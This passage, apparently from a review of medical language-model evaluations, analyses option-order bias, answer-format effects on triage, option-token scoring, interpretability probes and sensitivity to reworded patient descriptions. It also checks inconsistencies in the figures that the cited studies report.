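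The researchers argue that parsing cannot explain the loss, because only 2.1% of step-by-step replies were unreadable, compared with 1.4% of direct ones. But the candidiasis reply would not have counted as unreadable, since the parser found a letter in it. To judge whether parsing explains the loss, we would need to know how many replies reached the 256-token limit, which the paper does not report.

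Another problem is that its question-by-question counts don't match its main results. Step-by-step prompting turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, while 1,511 questions were right both times. These counts imply an accuracy of 54.1% for the direct prompt and 48.4% for the step-by-step prompt. Both are about 6.5 points higher than in the main results, though the gap between them is the same.

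Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports a score of 55.7% for the same 4B model on MedMCQA with a step-by-step prompt. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, used Google's prompt on 1,000 MedMCQA questions and measured 57.8%, although they had first removed questions that make no sense without their options. The prompt tells the model to end with "Final Answer:" and a letter, which a parser can look for. Both studies show that the model can score much higher than 41.9% when it reasons step by step, but neither tried a direct prompt, so they don't show that the reasoning helps.

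### Why a model may prefer a letter

A model can favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) calls these token bias and position bias. The study found that token bias was the main cause of models' preference for certain options, while position bias was less regular and depended on the model and the task. Its correction method, PriDe, reorders the options in a small sample of questions to estimate how much the model favours each letter. It then removes that preference from the probabilities for all the other questions, much as contextual calibration corrects for the preference it measures with "N/A".

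Models differ in which answer letter they favour. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), all the models leaned towards A even when A was not the first option, and the bias was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Most models in *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) leaned towards B or C, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found some that avoided D. A hospital therefore needs to measure the bias in its own model before it can correct for it.

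### The same letter for a different artery

Sadanandan and Behzadan illustrate this bias with a question about which of four arteries supplying the nose does not branch from the external carotid artery. MedGemma correctly chose B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. When the researchers shuffled the options, that artery moved to A, but the model still answered B, which was now a branch of the superior labial artery.

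They reordered all 4,183 questions in four ways:

| Change | Accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Every option moved one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
| Every option moved two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Only wrong options exchanged | 47.6% | 36.1% |

The last column averages 59.1%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Reordering the options has caused large losses before, with accuracy falling by between 13% and 75% in an early study cited by *GYROval* (2026). But two of the scores here are below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model would need some information about which answers are right to avoid them that often.

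The voting experiment in the same paper makes these scores even harder to accept. The researchers ran the model on 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders. Its accuracy averaged 45.1% per order, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, and its answers agreed across orders 70% of the time on average. Four orders could not average 45.1% if shuffling cut accuracy to between 20% and 27%.

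A scoring mistake would produce figures like those in the table. Suppose the software still used the original letters after the options had moved. If the right option went from B to A and the model correctly followed it, the software would record both a changed answer and an error. Now take a model that always sticks to the same option, wherever it stands. When every option moves one place, all its right answers (47.6%) would count as wrong, and about a third of its wrong answers would land on the old correct letter by luck:

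apparent accuracy = 52.4% / 3 ≈ 17%

That is close to the reported 20.2% and 21.9%. Swapping two wrong options would leave this model's accuracy unchanged, as in the table. Its answer letter would change whenever it had chosen one of those two options, which is about 35% of the time, close to the reported 36.1%. The artery example does use the new correct letter, so the mistake is not certain, but others can check the code, which the researchers have published.

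Two other details suggest errors in this part of the paper. The text reports that exchanging wrong options lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, but the table shows no loss. The paper also says that the model gave a different answer in each of five conditions for 16.9% of questions. With four answer letters, that would require at least one invalid reply for each of those questions, and few replies were invalid.

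Cocchieri and colleagues also tested MedGemma 4B's sensitivity to option order by always putting the correct option last, which should be especially hard for a model that favours A. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 52.2%. The flip rate may have been higher than this net loss of 5.6 points, but a loss of 20 to 27 points looks unlikely.

### Voting over several orders

Voting is a way to cancel the effect of option order. The software sends the model the same question several times with the options rearranged, translates each letter back into the option it stood for, and takes the most common answer. If the model tends to choose A, that tendency favours a different option each time.

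Voting across four orders of the options raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy to 49.0%, from an average of 45.1% with a single order. The model scored 47.6% on the full set of questions with the original order, so a hospital that switched from a single direct prompt to voting might gain little. The 95% confidence interval for the voting result is 46.0% to 52.1%, and voting takes four times as many runs.

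Medical researchers have used this idea since Medprompt, an earlier prompting method. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a survey that counted the idea among the few techniques that help consistently without further training. According to *GYROval*, it is the only workable remedy for the bias when a hosted model returns only text, because neither telling the model that the order is random nor asking it to reason removes the bias.

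A change in the model's answer when the options are reordered could also serve as a warning, and Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that a clinical system could decline to answer in such cases. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) cites earlier evidence that models were more often right on questions where the order had little effect. The MedGemma paper does not report accuracy separately for questions with high and low agreement across orders. In Hariprasad's experiment, agreement between differently worded prompts did not predict whether Gemma 2 was right, so a hospital would have to test the warning on its own model.

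### Reading the answer from the probabilities

The researchers also tried option-token scoring (they call it cloze scoring), in which the model never writes a reply. With this method, MedGemma 4B scored 51.8%, its best result with any method in the study, and MedGemma 27B scored 64.5% on 1,000 questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the models contain more knowledge than their written answers show. Their evidence for the 4B model is that taking the most probable option letter scored 4.2 points higher than the direct prompt. This gain is hard to explain. At temperature 0, a reply that begins with an option letter begins with the most probable one, so both methods should record the same answer. They can differ if the reply begins with other words, but the direct prompt asks for just a letter, and only 1.4% of its replies were unreadable. The two tests may have used different prompts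 or counted different tokens as letters.

The paper claims that option-token scoring recovers 26.3 points for the 27B model. That figure is the model's score on MedMCQA (64.5%) minus its score on PubMedQA (38.2%). The two benchmarks have different questions and different numbers of possible answers, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the scoring method. The paper has no direct-prompt result for the 27B model on MedMCQA.

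Google's results suggest the opposite. The *MedGemma Technical Report* lists a MedMCQA score of 74.2% for the 27B model when it wrote step-by-step answers with extra computation at answer time. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists 70.2% for the same model. Both scores are higher than the 64.5% from option-token scoring.

Hospitals can use option-token scoring with an open-weight model because they can see all its probabilities. The method works only when the software already has a complete list of possible answers, and it gives the clinician no explanation to check.

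### Which half of an abstract to keep

In the PubMedQA experiment, the researchers shortened the abstract that the model needs to answer the question. MedGemma 4B scored 45.8% with the full abstract, 44.5% with "back-truncation" to half its length and 13.8% with "front-truncation". The researchers describe back-truncation inconsistently. In their methods section and table, it keeps the last half of the abstract, but in their discussion it removes the end, and they advise hospitals to cut retrieved documents "from the end, not the beginning".

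The first description fits the other results better. The model scored 41.9% with only the abstract's concluding sentences and 28.9% with only its background. Conclusions usually come last, so a hospital that followed the advice could delete the most useful part.

The 13.8% is also far below the 34.5% that the model scored with no abstract. When it was given the background but no findings, it may have answered "maybe", which is sensible but seldom correct in PubMedQA.

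Even with the full abstract, the 4B model's 45.8% and the 27B model's 38.2% are surprisingly low. Google reports 73.4% and 76.8% for the same models on 500 PubMedQA questions. Google's prompt asked for reasoning first, while the study's prompt asked for a single word. The differences between the two set-ups, 28 and 39 points, are larger than almost any effect the study attributes to the prompt.

### Models trained to reason

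Sadanandan and Behzadan tested only MedGemma, so their result on asking a model to think step by step does not cover models trained to do so, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.

Step-by-step prompts don't generally make ordinary models less accurate. In *CLEAR* (2026), they improved the accuracy of most of 17 models on medical questions, with larger effects on MedQA than on MedMCQA. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), they added about 2% for two large general models and almost nothing for two smaller ones. Small models gain the least from these prompts, and a short token limit can easily turn that gain into a loss.

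Models trained to reason do well on medical exams. Bi and colleagues tested 172 open-weight models on 326,100 questions, 99.9% of them in Chinese, and found that reasoning models scored 20 to 40 points higher than general ones. Even DeepSeek-R1-8B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, averaged 69.5%. Every model received a step-by-step prompt and could write up to 2,048 tokens, eight times the limit in the MedGemma study. The parser searched for a phrase such as "The answer is B" and used the first letter only if it found no such phrase.

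This compares different models, so it can't show how much of the lead comes from reasoning. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* made a closer comparison by testing three reasoning models alongside the ordinary models they were built from. It found inconsistent answers, particularly in smaller models, and concluded that reasoning can do harm if this inconsistency isn't addressed.

Reasoning models also seem fairly steady when the order of the options changes, as do some other models. The table shows accuracy on MedMCQA in the experiment by Cocchieri and colleagues.

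| Model | Trained to reason | Original order | Correct option last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (closed) | Yes | 82.5% | 81.4% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Yes | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | Yes | 70.8% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | No | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| MediPhi 3.8B (medical) | No | 56.7% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | No | 57.8% | 52.2% |

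Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-3.5-mini did slightly better with the correct option last, although neither is a reasoning model. The two medical models lost more accuracy than the general models they are based on. MedGemma was still more accurate than Gemma 3 in both orders.

Replacing the correct option with "None of the provided options" caused much larger losses. MedGemma 4B chose this replacement only 4.8% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Gemma 3 4B and 45.0% for GPT-5-mini. If a clinician gives a model four possible diagnoses that are all wrong, the model will therefore usually choose one of them.

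Reasoning models need a token limit high enough for them to finish their answers. In the test by Bi and colleagues, the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 76.0%, while a related model with 70 billion parameters averaged 81.8%. The 2,048-token limit may have cut off more of the larger model's answers, but the researchers did not count how often this happened for each model.

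## Multiple choice or free text: whether triage errors come from the answer format

A model can recommend too little care when it has to choose a lettered option, even if it recommends the right care in its own words. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five closed models the same description of an asthma attack 25 times as multiple choice and 25 times as free text. With multiple choice, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The other two models, both Claude, recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

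The experiment responded to a 2026 paper by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. The study used 60 cases in 16 versions each. The tool could not ask questions and had to choose A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now).

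The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The two asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 failures.

### A second test on the original cases

Fraile Navarro and Sheng's group first concluded that the answer format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They withdrew that general claim after running six closed models on the original 60 cases, this time varying the wording and the answer format separately. A physician checked every case rewritten in a patient's style, and the group replaced eight rewrites that had changed the content or urgency.

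| Wording | Answer | Accuracy on all cases | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text now did slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies, but every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had been graded C. For ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and had to reduce this advice to one letter. They often chose C. When the tested models had to answer the same patient message with a letter, they chose D every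 time.

A physician who read two of the disputed emergency replies agreed that they amounted to C, and considered them appropriate and safe. Some of the apparent under-triage is therefore a disagreement about how to classify sensible advice. The experiment can't show how much, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and their advice may have changed too. About 60% of the free-text replies made the urgency depend on something the patient had not yet reported but could have supplied in a real conversation.

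### The format effect in open-weight models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to three open-weight models that a hospital could run on modest hardware. The models always chose the most probable token, and two judge models scored the free-text answers. The table shows the results for the patient-style wording.

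| Model | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, free text | Under-triaged cases, letter | Under-triaged cases, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 20 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 12 | 8 |

The smallest model did worse when it chose a letter than when it answered in free text, and the other two did better. The difference for Qwen3-8B could easily be due to chance, and a breakdown in the paper's appendix lists only 37 correct free-text answers for it (61.7%). The differences for the two Gemma models are statistically significant, though each is based on 60 cases.

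The benchmark accepts either C or D for 24 of the 60 cases, and a model that answered C every time would get 38 right, or 63%. Gemma 3 4B scored lower than that when it answered with letters.

Fourteen cases account for most of Gemma 3 4B's improvement in free text. In all 14, the model answered B when it had to give a letter, and in 13 its written answer amounted to C. Free text did not help with the most serious cases, as the model got none of the four unambiguous emergencies right in either format.

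The pairing of letters with recommendations was part of the problem. When the researchers tried all 23 other ways of assigning the four letters, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose to 69.8% on average, close to its free-text score. It kept its original recommendation in about 64% of these runs, so it was not simply choosing the letter B. It changed its recommendation in the other 36%, well below the 59.1% reported for MedGemma 4B on exam questions. Reassigning the letters lowered the scores of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B by only 2 to 3 points, so the original pairing does not explain most of their advantage with letters.

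Vague replies do not explain it either. Gemma 3 12B did not give a single level of urgency in four cases. For a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure, for example, it gave different advice for different readings. The judges had to convert these four replies to letters, and they chose an accepted letter each time.

### Looking inside the model

A wrong letter could mean that the model misjudged the patient, or that it judged the patient correctly but still gave the wrong answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, linear probes and a natural language autoencoder to examine the models' internal calculations and distinguish these possibilities.

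At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, 2,560 of them in Gemma 3 4B. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a mixture of features and then approximately rebuilds the original list from them. It has thousands of features (16,384 for the Gemma models) but can use only a small share at once. This restriction tends to produce features that respond to something recognisable. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was most active on the word "blood" in "white blood cell count". The rebuilt lists were off by about 14% for the Gemma models and 34% for Qwen3-8B, so the features don't fully describe the original lists.

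A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a fact about the case from the model's internal numbers. It multiplies each number x by a weight w and adds the results to a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A high score means "emergency". The researchers fitted the weights on 59 cases and tested the formula on the remaining one, repeating this until every case had been tested. A successful probe shows that the internal numbers contain the information, but the model may not use it.

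A natural language autoencoder describes in words a model's internal numbers at a chosen token. The researchers had one only for Gemma 3 12B, and two judge models classified its descriptions by topic.

The two prompts contained identical clinical text, and the letter version only added 50 to 60 tokens of instructions and options at the end. The comparison used three features from each model that respond to medical text but not to other text. In both versions, these features were most active on the patient's story, at nearly the same strength.

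They then trained probes on all the sparse autoencoder's features to predict whether emergency care was an accepted answer. The table shows the probes' AUROC, first for features from the patient's story and then for features at the last token before the reply.

| Model | Story, letter | Story, free text | Before reply, letter | Before reply, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
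| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The formats match closely on the patient's story mostly because of the design. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the story can't affect the numbers calculated for it. The probe's success on Gemma 3 4B is more informative, because that model chose an accepted letter in barely half the cases. Information about urgency was available inside the model, but its letters often didn't reflect it.

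At the last token before the answer letter, the three medical features were inactive in all 60 cases. In every case, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma 3 12B also changed from mainly medical at the end of the patient's story to mainly about the multiple-choice format at the last token before the letter, where they mentioned the medical content only in passing. The researchers produced no descriptions for the matching point in free text, so this change can't be compared between formats. They also estimated how much each active feature directly raised or lowered the scores of the four letters. In both Gemma models, features most active on the instructions and answer options accounted for over 91% of this direct influence. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues conclude that the format effect probably arises where the model turns its reading of the case into an answer.

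That conclusion is plausible, but the measurements are also consistent with other explanations. The probes lost about as much accuracy in free text as they did with letters, so this loss can't explain why the two formats gave different answers. For Qwen3-8B, the probe applied just before the answer letter was no better than chance, yet the model chose an accepted letter for 5 of the 8 mildest cases and 21 of the 28 most urgent. The model must have used information that the probe missed. The features were selected for medical text, so their inactivity on a token from the instructions is also unsurprising.

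To test whether the suspected features cause the format effect, the researchers changed them in Gemma 3 4B. At most 2 of the 60 answer letters changed, so the features may accompany the effect without causing it.

The explanation also applies only to changes that come after the case. Rewording the question changes the text the model reads, so its internal numbers can differ from the start. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found in *PSF-Med* that such rewording changed the yes-or-no answers of six medical models that process images in 8% to 58% of comparisons on chest X-rays. They also identified a feature about halfway through MedGemma 4B that tracks how the prompt is framed.

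### Whether the knowledge is intact

The letter format does not seem to be the only obstacle, because a model can contain the right information and still often fail to use it in free text. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases. Its free-text answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), although a linear probe on its internal activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

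Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour by subtracting 45% from 98.2%, but the two figures are on different scales. The 98.2% is an AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks the cases, while the 45% also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm.

The probe may also have had help from the way the researchers assembled the cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell written cases from real messages would already do well:

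AUROC = (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

The 45% may be too low because the software searched the replies for fixed keywords and would have missed warnings phrased differently. The study still gives reason to doubt that removing the answer letters is enough to make a small model act on signs of danger.

A correct multiple-choice answer can also overstate what a model knows, because the model can recognise the answer among the options. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% accuracy on medical questions when they saw the options and 57.0% when they had to name the diagnosis themselves. Qwen3-4B fell from 79.0% to 25.0% on a public set of skin cases, and gpt-oss 20B fell from 94.9% to 60.6% on a private one. A clinician who asks an open question should therefore not expect the accuracy that a developer reports for a multiple-choice exam.

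*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six difficult cases with medical images, once as multiple choice and once in free text. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the model's answer passed in only one format, 10 times in free text and 6 times as multiple choice.

Multiple-choice tests can still be useful for choosing between models. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which uses questions about hospital discharge summaries, the multiple-choice and free-text scores of 23 models had a correlation of 0.948. Models that did well in one format mostly did well in the other, but this is little evidence of whether a model's answer to a particular question will stay the same when the format changes.

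### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Converting replies to letters caused problems in the triage tests and may do so in research on prompt sensitivity in general. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring produces much of the sensitivity other researchers have reported. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three closed models on six general question sets. Each question appeared in 12 templates that varied the instruction, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer.

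The open-weight models were graded on multiple-choice questions both by option-token scoring and by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared the full reply with the correct answer.

On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under option-token scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

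Hua and colleagues report that the judged scores for Gemma 2 still ranged over 17 points. But 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, which is higher than the published one, so one of the two figures must be wrong. A range of 1.7 points would fit the published standard deviation.

Large spreads also appear under option-token scoring, where no reply can be unreadable. Sclar and colleagues found them with different layouts, and Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found them with clinicians' instructions. These findings are a common reply to this argument, but they don't settle the question, because the first token can be a poor guide to the written answer. Hua and colleagues count option-token scoring among the rigid methods, and their most dramatic example comes from it.

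Hua and colleagues' check with human markers is better evidence that some sensitivity is real. The markers read Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this happened for 48%. Gemma 2 always took the most probable token when answering those questions, so random sampling did not cause the changes. A stable average score can hide such changes, which matter to a clinician asking about a single patient.

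Tests on hospital records also suggest that the answer format doesn't explain all of the variation. Hager and colleagues accepted synonyms and repaired most format errors, yet Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis still changed by 18 points when the patients' test results came in a different order.

Judge models can also be sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of replies under two equivalent prompts, and their preference changed in 5 of 20 cases. Checking a reply against a known answer should be easier than choosing the better of two replies, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge when they used GPT-4o mini as the judge. In free-text triage, which is harder to mark, the two judges disagreed about 11.5% of the patient-style replies from the closed models. *JudgeSense* (2026) responds to Hua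 and colleagues by arguing that researchers need to measure a judge's sensitivity before they rely on it.

If hospital software depends on a model's reply, an unreadable reply is a failure even when the answer is medically correct. Most of Phi-4's JSON replies in Mehta's test were unreadable. Hospitals need to count unreadable replies separately from wrong answers, because a better parser may be enough to fix the unreadable ones. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a parser that recognises equivalent expressions, and its scores were about as stable across templates as the judge's.

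## Rewritten patient descriptions: when the model changes its answer and physicians do not

A changed answer counts against a model only if the rewrite preserves the meaning of the original. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (May 2026) checked the texts and discarded rewrites that altered the meaning. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead showed physicians the original and rewritten cases, then checked whether the models changed their advice when the physicians did not.

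### Checking the text

The May 2026 study used 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA and half from DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o mini rewrote each question in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, reordering sentences or reframing the final question. It had to preserve every number, dose and negation, and the severity and timing of the illness. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

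Researchers often check such rewrites by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Software treats two texts as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. This works poorly in medicine, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can have very similar embeddings.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) relied mainly on this kind of check. In one of the paper's examples, the software replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". The words appear in similar contexts, but they are not synonyms. A changed answer in that experiment could therefore be a reasonable response to a changed question, so the experiment's scores are not good evidence of prompt sensitivity.

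In the May study, Alkaeed and co-authors used three entailment models, which estimate the probability that one text follows from another, to test whether each rewrite and its original implied each other. A rewrite passed if at least two of the models gave a probability of 85% or more in both directions. Changing "severe chest pain" to "chest pain" should fail this test, because "chest pain" does not imply that the pain is severe.

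Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed. Two language models then judged whether these kept the clinical meaning, and a clinician reviewed them without seeing the models' verdicts. The models rejected 23, but the clinician reinstated 8, which left 1,761.

The clinician found fault with only 15 of the 1,776 rewrites, so the entailment models seem to have accepted few bad ones. But the clinician never reviewed the 224 that the entailment models discarded. If many of those were sound but unusually worded, the remaining rewrites are less unusual than what patients and doctors write, and the results understate the language models' sensitivity to rewording. A second clinician might also have faulted more or fewer of the rewrites.

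### Three measures of stability

The study covers 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used option-token scoring without random sampling, so a changed answer comes from the rewrite, not chance.

Their first measure is a flip rate, the share of rewrites that produce a different answer from the original question. The second is the average difference in confidence between the original and its rewrites. Confidence is the probability of the chosen option, with the probabilities of all five options scaled to add up to 100%.

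The third, worst-case instability, is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one version and wrong in at least one other. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 60% confidence. Eight rewrites give the same answer at 58%, and a ninth gives a wrong answer at 51%:

share of changed answers = 1 / 9 ≈ 11%  
change in confidence = (8 × 2 + 1 × 9) / 9 ≈ 2.8 points  
worst-case instability = 1, because the model got one version wrong

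Worst-case instability rises with the number of rewrites, even if the model stays the same. If each rewrite of a question that the model gets right has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong answer, the chance of at least one error is:

3 rewrites: 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%  
9 rewrites: 1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 37%  
20 rewrites: 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The study averaged just under nine rewrites per question, so its figures are not comparable with those from a test that used three or twenty.

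The changes are not independent. Llama 3.1 8B changed 7% of its answers on DiagnosisQA. If these changes had been spread at random, about 48% of questions would have had at least one changed answer, but only 20% were unstable. The measure of instability ignores switches from one wrong answer to another, which explains part of the gap. But the model got 80% of the original questions right, so most of its changes probably fell on a small group of questions where two options were nearly tied.

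### Medical training made no consistent difference

The table shows the four matched pairs of general and medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All figures are percentages, and "unstable" means worst-case instability.

| Model | Type | MedQA accuracy | Changed, DiagnosisQA | Changed, MedQA | Unstable, DiagnosisQA | Unstable, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 66 | 7 | 12 | 20 | 26 |
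| MedLLaMA3 8B | Medical | 51 | 9 | 16 | 24 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General | 49 | 11 | 7 | 30 | 18 |
| MedQwen 2.5 7B | Medical | 52 | 10 | 13 | 30 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | General | 38 | 16 | 15 | 28 | 27 |
| BioMistral 7B | Medical | 36 | 14 | 14 | 34 | 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | General | 56 | 10 | 12 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B Biomedical | Medical | 72 | 9 | about 15 | 18 | 37 |

Across all 16 models, 7% to 17% of answers changed, and 15% to 37% of questions were unstable. Qwen3 8B Biomedical had both the highest accuracy and the highest worst-case instability on MedQA. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the lowest share of unstable questions, 15%, but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. A model that gets a question wrong in every version counts as stable on this measure.

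The researchers compared seven matched pairs on both question sets. Only one of the 14 differences in how often the models changed their answers was statistically significant. On MedQA, MedQwen 2.5 7B changed its answers more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, by 5 points. Even if medical training had no effect, 14 independent comparisons would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one statistically significant difference.

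The medical model changed its answers more often than its general counterpart in six of the seven pairs on MedQA but in only three on DiagnosisQA. This gives little support to the 2024 conclusion from hospital records that clinical models are more brittle. The MedQwen 2.5 3B pair is barely informative because the medical training seems to have hardly changed the model, which had the same accuracy and average confidence as its general counterpart on both sets.

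Reframing the final question was among the most disruptive rewrites for many models, followed by replacing clinical terms with everyday language. Abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice usually mattered less. Patients seldom use clinical terms, so a model that does well on a doctor's description may do worse when a patient describes the same illness.

A model could have high confidence but low accuracy. Mistral 7B's average confidence on MedQA was 91%, but it answered only 38% of the questions correctly. Models whose confidence changed more were only slightly more likely to change their answers. This comparison uses one average per model, so it doesn't show whether a given model's low-confidence answers are the most likely to change. A hospital would need to know that before using low confidence as a warning.

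### The effect of quantisation

The main results come from models quantised to 4 bits. The researchers also ran the eight models in the table at 16 bits and concluded that quantisation had little effect on stability. Across 16 comparisons, worst-case instability was on average only 2.8 points higher at 4 bits, but it was higher in 13 of them.

Llama 3.1 8B changed the most on DiagnosisQA. Its share of changed answers rose from 3% to 7%, and its worst-case instability from 12% to 20%. On MedQA, its worst-case instability did not change, and Qwen 2.5 7B became 7 points more stable. Each set has about 100 questions, so one percentage point is about one question, and the figures for individual models are rough.

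### From patients' tone to physicians' decisions

The comparison with physicians grew out of *The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They altered messages from cancer patients and Reddit users in nine ways, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors or inserting exclamations like "good heavens". They then recorded whether each of four models advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

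The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some advice would have changed even if the messages had not. The researchers therefore ran the original messages several times and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed between runs. The altered messages changed the advice about managing at home roughly 7 percentage points more often than repeat runs did, and the other two recommendations 2 to 3 points more often. Colourful language had the largest effect, at about 13 points for managing at home.

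Clinicians had labelled only some of the original cases and none of the altered ones, so the study could not show whether the new wording would also have changed a doctor's answers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) added this comparison by having clinicians answer the same three questions about altered cases without seeing the models' answers.

Gourabathina and colleagues then built a larger test from 1,954 cases, including patients' messages, exam questions and short clinical scenarios. Versions rewritten by GPT-4o brought the total to 6,232. The model swapped or removed the patient's gender and, in the patients' messages, made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. These tone changes were milder than in 2025, adding at most one or two words such as "really" or "maybe" per sentence.

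Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, provided 7,356 annotations. Three of them read each annotated version, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their majority vote on the original version served as the correct answer. The physicians covered 2,454 scenarios, or 39% of the total, so they can be compared directly with the models only on those.

### When the physicians' majority stayed the same

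The researchers compared accuracy on all cases, then on only those where the physicians' majority decision was the same for the original and the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four kinds of rewrite, in percentage points.

| Rater | Overall | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
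| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 |

One entry differs from the published table, which lists a loss of 12.5 points for DeepSeek-R1 on seeing a clinician. With that figure, the three losses would average 10.9 points, not the published 14.2. The paper's appendix gives the accuracies for each rewrite, and these point to a misprint:

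loss on seeing a clinician = (23.1 + 23.7 + 21.4 + 21.8) / 4 = 22.5  
overall loss = (0.7 + 22.5 + 19.5) / 3 ≈ 14.2

MedGemma's small loss of accuracy does not make it the best choice, because it was right on only 74.2% of the original cases. Always giving the more common answer to each question would be right about 84% to 86% of the time. The average loss also combines larger changes in both directions. Removing the patient's gender lowered MedGemma's accuracy on managing at home by 6.3 points, while an uncertain tone raised its accuracy on tests and referrals by 3.1 points.

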